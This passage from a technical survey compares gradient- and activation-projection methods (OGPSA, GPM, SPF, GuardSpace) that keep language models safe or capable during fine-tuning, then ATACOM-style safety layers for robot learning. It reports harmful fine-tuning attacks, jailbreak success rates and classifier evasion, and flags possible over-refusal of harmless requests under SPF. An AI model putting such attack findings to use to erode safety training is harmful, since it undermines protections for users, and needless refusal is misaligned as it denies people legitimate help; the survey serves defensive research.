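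## Projecting out loss gradients, and protecting safety during later training

NSPO protects capability using a constraint computed from activations. OGPSA also protects capability but uses reference gradients. SPF and GuardSpace protect safety while the model learns a new task.

### How OGPSA works

Sun and colleagues compute OGPSA's reference gradients from a few small datasets that each represent one general ability. The experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers from a dataset called UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from one called HaluEval. Training then goes as follows:

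1. Every few steps, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each reference dataset. Each gradient has one entry for every weight in the model.
2. It turns these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, dropping any that add almost nothing new.
3. At every step, it computes the safety gradient and subtracts the components along those vectors.
4. It updates the model with what remains.

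For a model with three weights, suppose the helpfulness gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the truthfulness gradient is (3, 4, 2). Scaling the helpfulness gradient to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The truthfulness gradient has a component of 5 along this vector, and subtracting that leaves (0, 0, 2), which scales to (0, 0, 1). A safety gradient of (5, 0, 1) has components of 3 and 1 along the two unit vectors, and subtracting these leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0). This vector is orthogonal to both reference gradients, so a small step along it leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order.

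Sun and colleagues prove that no other permitted direction lowers the safety loss faster. Let g be the safety gradient and v any vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the reference gradients. Split g into a part g∥ inside the span of the reference gradients and a part g⊥ perpendicular to it. A step along v changes the safety loss at the rate

⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g∥, v⟩ + ⟨g⊥, v⟩ = ⟨g⊥, v⟩ ≥ −‖g⊥‖

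The first term vanishes because v is perpendicular to everything in the span. The inequality holds because the absolute value of the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The loss falls at the maximum rate, ‖g⊥‖, when v points opposite to g⊥, which is the direction of OGPSA's update. In the example, this rate is 4, compared with 5.1 for the full gradient. If g⊥ is zero, no permitted direction lowers the safety loss to first order.

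The argument holds for any orthogonal projection, so NSPO's projected gradient is also the steepest direction within its own subspace. But NSPO restricts the update much more than OGPSA does. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, NSPO removes 4,096 dimensions from the update for every activation direction it blocks, one for each output, whereas OGPSA with two reference datasets removes two dimensions across the whole model.

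OGPSA therefore protects far less than NSPO. It holds two average losses steady, while NSPO's condition applies to every token in the sample. An update that improves half the helpfulness examples and damages the other half equally would satisfy OGPSA's constraint. It is surprising that removing two directions out of billions has much effect. If the safety gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the protected directions, the projected gradient would keep 99.5% of its length. Sun and colleagues leave measuring such gradient conflicts to future work.

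### What the OGPSA results show

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, but not with reinforcement learning. The projection could be applied to a policy gradient without modification, but policy gradients are noisier, so the results may not carry over.

The headline result is for SFT followed by DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where OGPSA raises the "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. The average gain is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, relative to the model before safety training. The last column below shows how much each test adds to the 8.76-point rise. Higher scores are better on every test.

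| Test | Before | SFT, then DPO | With OGPSA | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful prompts refused | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | −0.31 |
| WildChat, toxic prompts refused | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | −1.38 |
| Stereotype, prompts refused | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | +0.04 |
| StrongReject, resistance to jailbreaks | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | +0.36 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | +7.51 |
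| GPQA, graduate-level science | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | +0.10 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | −0.20 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | +1.87 |
| HHH, helpful and honest answers | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | +0.07 |
| AdvGLUE, robustness | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | +0.70 |

SimpleQA accounts for 86% of the rise. The original model answers only about 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a change of 2.5 percentage points counts as a relative change of 75%. The most convincing result in the table is the 12-point recovery on IFEval, which brings instruction following almost back to its original level.

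On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, OGPSA raises the average gain from 19.74% with plain training to 32.98%. SimpleQA adds 15.8 points to that difference, which is more than the whole increase. Across the other nine tests, OGPSA averages 28.6%, slightly behind plain training at 31.4%, but this average is no fairer because WildChat dominates it. OGPSA raised Llama's IFEval score from 43.25% to 57.67% and its AdvGLUE score from 34.51% to 43.73%, but lowered WildChat refusals from 59.4% to 45.8%. The individual scores suggest that OGPSA reduces the alignment tax, sometimes at the expense of safety.

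The experiments can't show whether OGPSA causes needless refusals, because they include XSTest's harmful prompts, on which refusing is correct, but not its safe ones. The results also have no error bars, and the tables give two HHH scores, 89.97% and 87.07%, for what should be the same SFT configuration, so a difference of two or three points on one test means little.

A small reference dataset seems to be enough. With DPO, Sun and colleagues tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples per reference direction. SimpleQA stayed between 3.24% and 3.37%, and IFEval varied between 61.18% and 64.33% with no trend. They recommend 100 to 200 examples. The usual alternative, mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, preserved capability about as well, but the model scored only 46.89% on StrongReject, compared with 72.64% for OGPSA.

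The choice of reference data has a less predictable effect. In the SFT runs, helpfulness examples alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.16%, while truthfulness examples alone restored it to 3.70%. This fits the idea that a reference gradient protects the ability it represents. But 200 grade-school mathematics problems restored the score to 3.44%, although they contain none of the facts tested in SimpleQA. One possible explanation is that training on refusals makes the model decline factual questions, and any reference data with definite answers counteracts this. The SimpleQA score would then depend as much on how often the model attempts an answer as on its knowledge.

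### The comparison with an activation-based method

Sun and colleagues also compared OGPSA with Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), a close relative of NSPO. Saha, Garg and Roy developed GPM for image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks (*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, 2021). After each task, GPM runs a sample of the training data through the network, finds the main directions of each layer's inputs, and stores them as the columns of a matrix M. On later tasks it replaces the gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, which removes the same kind of component as NSPO's projection does.

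NSPO uses a fixed eigenvalue threshold, whereas GPM keeps the fewest directions that together account for a set share of the layer's total squared activation. After each new task, GPM removes the part of the new activations that the stored directions already cover, then adds directions only for what remains.

Saha and colleagues give two reasons for storing activations rather than gradients. First, activations take orders of magnitude less memory than the gradients stored by an earlier method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which kept many per task, each with one entry per weight. Second, a stored gradient describes the loss only near the weights where it was computed, so Orthogonal Gradient Descent needs small learning rates. The memory argument is weaker against OGPSA, which keeps only two directions.

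On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT, the two methods are close on most tests:

| Test | Before | SFT | SFT with GPM | SFT with OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 | 61.60 | 57.60 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 86.66 | 87.37 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 3.61 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.00 | 73.21 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 61.92 | 63.03 |

OGPSA has a higher average gain than GPM, 39.06% against 32.64%, but the order again depends on SimpleQA. Without SimpleQA, GPM's average gain would be 43.8% and OGPSA's 42.5%, both below plain SFT's 46.2%. On individual benchmarks, GPM recovers most of the loss in instruction following and loses slightly less safety on WildChat. GPM's threshold determines how much it protects, and Sun and colleagues don't report varying it. The comparison is weak evidence for using gradients over activations, and it is no evidence about NSPO,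 which trains with a different algorithm on different data.

### Why reference gradients need refreshing

A reference gradient gives the slope of a loss at the weights where it was computed, and the slope changes as training moves the weights. Suppose the protected loss is ½(a² + b²) and the weights start at (1, 0). The gradient is (1, 0), so the projection allows movement along b. Once the weights reach (1, 0.5), the gradient is (1, 0.5), and moving further in the same direction raises the loss. Recomputing the projection there would change the allowed direction, but a fixed projection would still allow movement along b.

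Sun and colleagues tested different refresh intervals while training Qwen with DPO. At their batch size of 128, one pass through 10,000 examples takes about 78 steps, so refreshing every 5 steps means about 16 refreshes.

| Refresh interval | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 | 63.60 |
| Never refreshed | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 | 65.07 |
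| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 | 65.04 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 | 72.64 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 | 80.59 |

A projection that is never refreshed does not protect the SimpleQA score, which rises with each increase in refresh frequency. MMLU falls as the frequency increases, and IFEval is lowest when refreshing is most frequent. The SFT runs support refreshing more clearly. Without it, SimpleQA was 1.02% and IFEval 58.04%, both close to plain SFT. Refreshing every 30 steps raised them to 3.61% and 63.03%.

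The theory doesn't predict the rise in StrongReject scores. To first order, a projection can only slow the descent of the safety loss, yet DPO with OGPSA produced a safer model than DPO alone, and refreshing more often made it safer still. Either the safety loss predicts the safety score poorly, or the scores are noisier than they look.

Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA adds 61% to the training time, although it processes only 11% more tokens. The extra backward passes can't explain most of the delay, so it probably comes from storing and multiplying vectors with over 7 billion entries across several GPUs. Each vector takes about 15 GB at two bytes per entry. In reinforcement learning, where generating responses takes much of the time, the overhead would probably be a smaller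 share of the training time.

### SPF: keeping task updates away from safety

SPF and GuardSpace come from different research groups, though both first authors are named Zhang. The provider of a commercial fine-tuning service runs the training, so it can enforce either projection regardless of what data the customer supplies.

In SPF, Zhang and colleagues measure the safety gradient on a single example, a question about bypassing safety checks followed by a refusal. At each step, the trainer computes this gradient, g_s, and the task gradient, g_u. A step against g_u changes the safety loss by about −η⟨g_s, g_u⟩, where η is the learning rate. If the inner product is zero or positive, the step doesn't raise the safety loss to first order, and the trainer applies it unchanged. If it is negative, the trainer projects the task gradient before applying the step.

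SPF projects the gradient of each weight matrix separately. Let G_s and G_u be the safety and task gradients for one matrix. SPF uses the k strongest left singular vectors of G_s, the output directions along which the safety gradient is largest, as the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces G_u with G_u − UUᵀG_u. Unlike NSPO, SPF multiplies on the left, so it restricts which outputs can change.

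For example, take k = 1 and

G_s = [ 2  1 ; 0  0 ],  G_u = [ −3  1 ; 1  2 ]

The inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, so the two gradients conflict. The safety gradient affects only the first output, so SPF deletes the whole first row of G_u, leaving [ 0  0 ; 1  2 ]. OGPSA's subtraction would have left [ −1  2 ; 1  2 ], which is also perpendicular to G_s but still changes the first output. SPF's stricter rule blocks the output direction for every input, which may help SPF generalise from one example.

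Zhang and colleagues justify a small k by measuring how concentrated the gradients are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 10 singular vectors account for 85% of the squared length of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. They also found that the main gradient directions from one safety example overlap with those from a full batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this concentration may reflect the short, similar wording of refusals, since the gradient from one example can't have more independent directions in a layer than the example has tokens.

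### How far can safety drift?

Even if every step is perpendicular to the safety gradient, the safety loss can rise because its slope changes along the way. Zhang and colleagues bound this rise. Assume that the gradient of the safety loss changes by at most L_s per unit of distance, and let P be the projection that SPF applies to the task gradient. A step of −ηPg_u then satisfies

rise in safety loss ≤ −η⟨g_s, Pg_u⟩ + ½L_s η²‖Pg_u‖² = ½L_s η²‖Pg_u‖²

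The first term is zero if P removes the safety gradient completely. The rest of the bound is proportional to η², so halving the learning rate reduces the bound for each step to a quarter. Even if training then needs twice as many steps, the total bound halves.

To bound the whole run, they use the fact that long steps should also make progress on the task. If the task loss falls by D over T steps, their bound on the expected total rise in the safety loss is

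L_s ηD + ½L_s L η³Tσ²

where L is the corresponding smoothness constant for the task loss and σ² is the variance of the task gradient. The proof drops a term here. Its progress estimate limits the true gradient, but the model moves along a noisy estimate, whose average squared length can be larger by σ². Including that adds ½L_s η²Tσ² to the bound. Since the proof assumes η ≤ 1/L, the missing term is at least as large as the noise term it keeps. The corrected bound still shrinks in proportion to η for a fixed total ηT, so the conclusion survives.

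The assumption that P removes the safety gradient completely is harder to satisfy. If 10 singular vectors hold 85% of the squared length, the remaining 15% corresponds to 39% of the length, and the first-order term needn't vanish. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used AdamW. So the bound explains why a small learning rate should help, but it isn't a guarantee for the models tested.

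### What SPF achieved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models for five epochs (passes through the data). All the runs used supervised fine-tuning, so SPF too is untested with reinforcement learning. The table shows the ASR before training, after plain fine-tuning and after SPF, in per cent:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 1.5 → 95.5 → 1.9 | 23.6 → 98.5 → 24.0 | 12.1 → 98.8 → 12.4 |
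| Mathematics | 1.5 → 7.6 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 29.4 → 1.8 | 12.1 → 14.5 → 0.3 |
| Code | 1.5 → 28.5 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 34.5 → 4.2 | 12.1 → 21.8 → 1.5 |

SPF barely reduced accuracy on the new task. Llama scored 84.7% on mathematics with SPF, compared with 84.9% after plain fine-tuning and 76.7% before training. On a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, SPF took 1.61 GPU-hours, against 1.26 for plain fine-tuning. A k of 10 to 20 worked best, and values of 100 or more began to reduce mathematical accuracy.

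In the mathematics and code runs, the models became much safer than they were originally, which merely preserving safety wouldn't achieve. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SPF's one-sided rule, which blocks steps that would raise the safety loss but keeps those that lower it, so small improvements accumulate. The safety loss here measures how readily the model gives one particular refusal. Lowering it for thousands of steps could also make the model refuse harmless requests, and none of the reported tests would detect that.

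Strong attacks still succeed fairly often. On models trained on code with SPF, the automated attack AutoDAN-Turbo had an attack success rate of 12.9% for Llama, 25.8% for Qwen and 33.6% for Mistral. Before any fine-tuning, the rates were 36.6%, 82.7% and 96.9%.

### GuardSpace: a null space from harmful prompts

GuardSpace (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) is closer to NSPO, with a projection matrix P built from the activations of harmful prompts. It uses low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune with less memory and compute. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W.

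Like NESS, GuardSpace builds the projection P into the layer, which computes (W′ + BAP)x. If PX = 0 for the harmful inputs X, changing B or A cannot affect the layer's output on those inputs, whichever optimiser the trainer uses.

Zhang and colleagues set the adapters' starting values in a second step. They multiply W by C = XXᵀ, computed from harmful prompts, and decompose the product into components ranked by their effect on those prompts. They freeze the strong components and build the adapters from the 128 weakest. They then set W′ to W minus the initial BAP so that the model's initial outputs stay the same.

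As written, the method keeps only eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. With 520 prompts, many layers probably have few or no such eigenvectors, so the implementation presumably uses a threshold, as NSPO does.

The main experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on a task dataset in which 10% of the examples are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. These are the results for grade-school mathematics, along with an ablation:

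| Method | Harmful score (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary low-rank adapters | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| AsFT, an earlier defence | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace without the special starting values | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projection provides nearly all the protection. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 prompts. If so, the projection prevented about 121 harmful answers, while the special starting values prevented about four, which could easily be chance.

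GuardSpace's advantage over AsFT depends on how much of the data is harmful. With a clean dataset, AsFT had a harmful score of 2.4% and GuardSpace 2.8%. With 20% harmful examples, AsFT's score rose to 20.8%, while GuardSpace's was 2.4%. GuardSpace also kept harmful scores low on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2%. The projection didn't cause this fall, since ordinary adapters lowered accuracy to a similar 69.8%.

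Another ablation varied the number of prompts used to compute the projection. With 120 prompts the harmful score was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it dropped to between 4% and 6%. These results are better evidence than NSPO's ablations that the contents of the activation matrix matter. However, these GuardSpace experiments all use supervised fine-tuning. Its projection could be used unchanged in a policy trained by reinforcement learning, since it doesn't depend on where the gradient comes from. SPF would need more care, because noise in a policy gradient could flip the sign of the inner product that determines whether to project.

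### Choosing between the designs

A projection built from activations suits a developer who wants a strong constraint. When the null space is exact, it protects the outputs on every sampled token for steps of any size, and the trainer computes it only once. It is also the only kind tested directly with reinforcement learning, in NSPO. A projection built from reference gradients protects only average losses, and only for small steps, but it leaves the model much freer to learn. It also covers every trainable parameter, including the biases and normalisation weights that NSPO's matrices miss. It is a sensible next option if a model barely improves under an activation constraint.

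Whether to refresh the projection depends largely on that choice. A reference gradient becomes outdated as the weights move, and OGPSA's results show that a fixed one can lose most of its effect. An activation matrix becomes outdated only if the layers' inputs drift, and recomputing it from a partly trained model would then protect the model's current behaviour, including any damage already done. If an activation-based run starts to lose capability, returning to an earlier checkpoint and enlarging the protected sample is therefore safer than refreshing the projection.

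What to protect depends on what the next stage of training is likely to damage, but protecting safety seems to take less data than protecting general capability, perhaps because refusals resemble one another. SPF used one example and GuardSpace a few hundred prompts. General capability is much broader, so any sample will leave some skills uncovered. A developer could use NSPO to make a model safe and then GuardSpace to keep it safe during later fine-tuning, collecting the harmful-prompt activations after the safety training. The published experiments test each stage separately, so the combination would still need testing for both safety and capability.

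## Null-space constraints on a robot's actions

A robot arm can cause damage if it hits a table during training, so ATACOM (Acting on the TAngent Space of the COnstraint Manifold) aims to keep the robot within its physical limits from the first training step.

ATACOM modifies each action the policy outputs, during and after training. Unlike NSPO, it doesn't constrain the policy's parameters. Its null space depends on the robot's current state, so the controller must recompute it at every control step.

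### From a limit to a safe action

Liu and colleagues write each limit as a function k of the state s that must stay at or below zero. They also assume a known model of the robot's motion,

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u

where ṡ is the velocity of the state, u is the action the robot executes, f is the drift (how the state moves without any action) and G describes the effect of the action. At each control step, ATACOM does the following:

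1. It measures the state and sets a slack variable μ for each limit to the unused room, −k(s). The equation k(s) + μ = 0 defines a surface, called the constraint manifold.
2. It computes the Jacobian J, which describes how k(s) + μ responds to the action and to changes in the slack.
3. It finds a basis B for the null space of J. These basis vectors are the directions tangent to the surface.
4. The policy's output a supplies the coordinates in that basis, so the proposed motion is Ba.
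5. It adds one term to cancel any drift towards a limit and another to pull the state back if it has left the surface.

The full command, for the action and the slack together, is

−J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Ba

Here ψ is the rate at which drift changes k, c is the current value of k(s) + μ, and λ sets the strength of the pull. J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, gives the smallest command that produces a given change.

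For example, suppose a joint must keep its position s at or below 0, and the action sets its velocity. With a slack variable μ, the surface is the line s + μ = 0, its Jacobian is (1, 1), and the tangent direction is (1, −1)/√2. At s = −2, the slack is 2. An output of 0.71 changes (s, μ) by (0.5, −0.5), to s = −1.5 and μ = 1.5, which is still on the line.

The slack also has to stay positive, since four more of these moves would take the joint to s = 0.5, past its limit but still on the line. ATACOM keeps the slack positive by multiplying the slack's speed by a factor α that falls to zero as the room runs out. One choice is α = e^(βμ) − 1, where β is a constant that the designer picks. The Jacobian becomes (1, α) and the tangent direction becomes (α, −1)/√(1 + α²), so the joint moves at α/√(1 + α²) times the requested speed. With β = 10, this gives:

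| Room left | α | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 147 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 1% |

In continuous time, the joint can get arbitrarily close to the limit but never reaches it. A smaller β makes the joint slow down earlier. With β = 1, the joint has slowed to 10% of the requested speed by the time it is 0.1 from the limit.

### Choosing the tangent directions

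The vector (−1, 1)/√2 spans the same null space as (1, −1)/√2. Standard routines such as QR and singular value decomposition can return one vector in one state and the other in a nearby state. An output of 0.71 would then move the joint towards its limit in one state and away from it in the next, which makes it very hard for the policy to learn what its outputs do.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* solves this by projecting the robot's original action axes onto the tangent space. The basis is

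N = (I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J)Z

where the columns of Z are the action axes, with zeros in the slack coordinates. For J = (1, 1), the matrix in brackets is ½[ 1  −1 ; −1  1 ], and it turns the axis (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). A positive output therefore always moves the joint forwards. The same paper replaces an older slack formula, k + ½μ² = 0, which had a similar flaw. At s = −2 it allows both μ = 2 and μ = −2, and the tangent vectors at those two points can send the joint in opposite directions.

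The projected vectors generally aren't perpendicular to each other or of unit length. Liu and colleagues' later version starts from a perpendicular basis and rotates it to match the original action axes as closely as possible. This works for most limits of the form k(s) ≤ 0. But if a robot has to stay exactly on the surface of a sphere, the hairy ball theorem rules out any basis that varies smoothly everywhere.

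### What the safety theorem requires

The main theorem states that a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, and one that starts slightly outside moves back towards it. The proof tracks the size of c. The tangent motion doesn't change c, because JB = 0, and the compensation term cancels the drift. This leaves only the pull towards the manifold, so ċ = −λc. With λ = 10, a violation shrinks by 63% every tenth of a second.

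The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The designer knows every limit as a function with continuous derivatives.
- The model of the robot's motion is accurate.
- The number of limits with no room left never exceeds the number of independent control inputs, and the robot can respond to each of them separately.
- The motors are strong enough to carry out the command.
- The robot doesn't start where the pull vanishes. If an obstacle fills the space between −1 and 1, then k = 1 − s² has zero slope at the centre, so ATACOM can't tell which way to leave.

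If the action sets acceleration, it has no immediate effect on position, so Liu and colleagues replace a limit on position with one that also involves velocity. For a joint that must stay below s = 10 m, for example, the new condition could be ṡ ≤ 2(10 − s). The joint may move at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the limit, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. To approach at the maximum allowed speed from 1 m away, it must be able to brake at 4 m/s².

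Real robots also experience disturbances and modelling errors. If these never exceed ω, and k changes by at most L per unit of distance, then by another theorem, violations stay below η as long as the gain λ ≥ Lω/η. With L = 1 and a disturbance of 0.05 m/s, a gain of 5 limits violations to 1 cm and a gain of 50 limits them to 1 mm.

That calculation assumes continuous control. If the controller updates 50 times a second, the same disturbance can push the robot 1 mm between updates, so no gain can guarantee a smaller error. With a gain above 100, each correction would overshoot by more than the original error. Slow updates can also turn an ordinary action into a violation. In the table above, a joint with 0.1 left and a requested speed of 1 moves 0.017 in one step at 50 updates a second, but at 5 updates a second it moves 0.17, which takes it past the limit.

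### Results in simulation

In the simplest test, Liu and colleagues trained a point robot to go around a fixed obstacle. It never hit the obstacle during training in 25 runs of each setting. Moving obstacles were harder because ATACOM also needs their velocity. The next table shows how often the robot reached its target without a collision when ten obstacles moved in fixed circles. A hand-written controller steered the robot, so this test does not measure learning.

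| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocity | Velocity estimated from noisy positions | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Some of the collisions with exact velocities happened because several obstacles closed in at once and left no safe action, which violates the theorem's conditions.

The hardest simulated task was air hockey with a seven-joint KUKA arm and 21 limits. The arm learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. With an accurate model of its top speed, the arm violated a limit in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the 50 Hz control frequency and to tracking errors. When the modelled top speed was too high, the arm both scored and broke its limits more often. A modelled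 speed that was too low generally had the opposite effect.

They also compared ATACOM with a control barrier function on a simulated quadrotor. A control barrier function is a safety filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the requested one. ATACOM was safer and coped better with disturbances. It was also quicker to compute, but this saved only about 7 minutes in 5 hours of training.

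*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* compares ATACOM more broadly, using three baselines: plain SAC, SafeLayer (which corrects an action only when it would violate a constraint), and a hand-written controller that heads straight for the target. On tasks where an arm had to reach around a table or into a shelf, the policies trained with ATACOM performed best. In a navigation task with another robot in the way, ATACOM had far fewer collisions than SAC or SafeLayer. But adding ATACOM to the hand-written controller worked better still, so the safety layer contributed more than the learning on that task.

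In the paper's most demanding simulation, a robot delivered a cup of water while a person moved around the same table. A neural network estimated the distance to the person's body, and ATACOM used that distance as a constraint. The robot averaged 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps, with a standard deviation of 8.1. If the controller ran at 30 Hz, as it did in the arm tasks, that is about one collision for every two hours of motion. This rate is low for a robot that is still learning, but it would be unacceptable with a real person at the table.

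### Results on real robots

The same research group then ran the trained policies on a real TIAGo++ robot. In 25 trials of reaching into a shelf, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time and never collided. In 25 trials with a person who ignored it, the robot delivered a cup, filled with sugar instead of water, without spilling in 96% of trials and again never collided. With only 25 trials of each task, seeing no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. Both experiments relied on motion capture to locate the objects and the person precisely.

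Those policies had finished learning before they reached the robot, but Liu and colleagues let a real arm continue learning air hockey. Their policy scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% in reality, because the puck and the arm moved differently. After 3,000 training episodes over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%. A planning method without learning scored on 30%, although it hit the puck harder, at 1.23 m/s compared with 0.97 m/s.

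The largest violation in the evaluation rounds of 100 shots each was close to zero, though I would expect worse violations in the exploratory shots between rounds. Still, the experiment shows that a fast robot can improve through trial and error on real hardware, which was the purpose of the method. Starting the policy in simulation also mattered, because training from scratch would have taken over 100 hours.

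### Learning the limits from data

Some limits are difficult to write down in advance. A cart may be keeping its pole upright but already moving too fast to stay within the limits of its rail. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends ATACOM to learn such limits. The extended method, D-ATACOM, trains a network to predict the total future violation, with later violations counting for less. If the cart will exceed its limit by 0.5 in three steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the predicted value is 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36, even though the current state is safe.

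The network predicts a distribution instead of a single number. D-ATACOM constrains the average of the worst outcomes in that distribution, so it is more conservative where the prediction is uncertain. It also adjusts the limit on this average during training, because a limit of zero would leave the robot almost nowhere to explore.

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with several CMDP methods over 25 runs. In a navigation task, it was safer and more successful than all of them. On the cart, it learned faster than most while keeping violations small, and SAC scored higher only by ignoring the limit on the pole's angle. In air hockey with a three-joint arm, D-ATACOM was safer than the CMDP methods but learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, because it hit more cautiously near the edge of the table.

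Learning the limits loses part of ATACOM's advantage because the robot has to enter unsafe states to find out that they are unsafe. Günster and colleagues therefore still consider training on real robots difficult. D-ATACOM also needs a model of the robot's own motion, and it could not solve the seven-joint air hockey task.

### Slowing down only on the way in

ATACOM also slows a robot that is moving away from a limit. In the earlier table, a joint with 0.01 left moves at 10% of the requested speed in either direction. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATACOM-DC, which checks whether the requested action would increase each k and switches off the limits that the action moves away from. The joint can then retreat at full speed.

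They tested the change in simulation only, with 15 runs per experiment. It sped up learning and generally improved final performance in air hockey and quadrotor flight. Violations were higher in the first epochs, when the robot moved more freely, and then similar or lower. Adding the change to D-ATACOM helped in one version of planar air hockey and had no clear effect in another.

Magliano and colleagues argue that ATACOM-DC keeps the original safety guarantee because it changes only how it treats safe actions. I think this argument fails in sharp corners. Suppose a robot in a plane must satisfy x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 2x, and it is at (0, −0.01). The policy requests the velocity (1, 1), which would move the robot away from the limit y ≤ 2x, so ATACOM-DC switches that limit off. But the robot is already at the limit x ≤ 0, so the safety layer removes the motion in x. The remaining velocity, (0, 1),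 takes the robot through the limit that is switched off. Violations in their tests were close to zero, so such corners may be rare in practice, but a designer who needs the guarantee should check the final action against every limit again.

### Adding ATACOM to a finished policy

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added ATACOM as a safety layer to the outputs of two large robot policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. They used no reinforcement learning. The policy π0 ran at 15 Hz and controlled a real arm that moved fruit, balls and other objects into a box, while the safety layer updated at 60 Hz. The layer kept the motions of the arm, which had often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without it, within the limits. Success rates were similar overall, and the average time for a successful attempt rose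 from 23 to 25 seconds with the layer.

The other policy, OCTO, played simulated air hockey. It broke the limits heavily even though it was trained on safe demonstrations, and adding ATACOM stopped the violations without lowering the success rate. This is good evidence that safe training data isn't enough to make a policy safe. It also shows that ATACOM can help a policy that never trained with it.

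### What safety during learning costs

The main burden of using ATACOM is writing the limits, modelling the robot and providing sensors that can locate everything it might hit. In the experiments by Tölle and colleagues, people manually drew the bounding boxes around the obstacles. An unlisted obstacle has no slack variable, so ATACOM won't prevent the robot from driving into it at full speed.

The constraints' effect on performance depends on the task. When the best strategy breaks a limit, a safe policy has to score lower. Magliano and colleagues found this in quadrotor flight and in one version of planar air hockey, where unconstrained SAC scored higher but kept violating the constraints. But on the seven-joint air hockey task, SAC could not learn at all without the constraint information. The limits kept the arm in the small region where useful play happens, so they improved both safety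 and learning speed.

A designer can trade some caution for speed by raising β, but the robot then brakes later and needs faster control. ATACOM also accounts for only the immediate effect of an action, so a robot can obey every limit and still get trapped between obstacles.

### Why a language model has no comparable limit

A language model's state changes in a simple way, with each new token added to the text, but we have no k for harm in that text. For a robot arm, k can be the distance to a table, which anyone can measure with a ruler. Harm in text can't be measured like this, because the same paragraph about insulin doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else. Tölle and colleagues note that even for robots, nobody can list every safety constraint in advance for open-world tasks.

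A developer could use a harm classifier's score as k, but the score is only an estimate, and an attacker can search for text that the classifier misjudges. ATACOM also needs small steps, so that the robot can slow down as it nears the constraint boundary. A language model writes in whole tokens, and a single word can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. The model's internal activations vary continuously, but a tiny change in them can still switch the next token, so moving in a tangent direction there doesn't guarantee that the text stays acceptable.

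NSPO avoids the need for such a function by relying on the reward for safety. A classifier can still block a harmful answer after the model writes it, which is useful in deployment but does not give the policy a set of safe directions to explore during training.

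## Choosing between null-space projection and other constrained methods

NSPO blocks all movement along the protected directions. Most constrained reinforcement learning is less strict because it allows a cost up to a set limit.

### One training step under different rules

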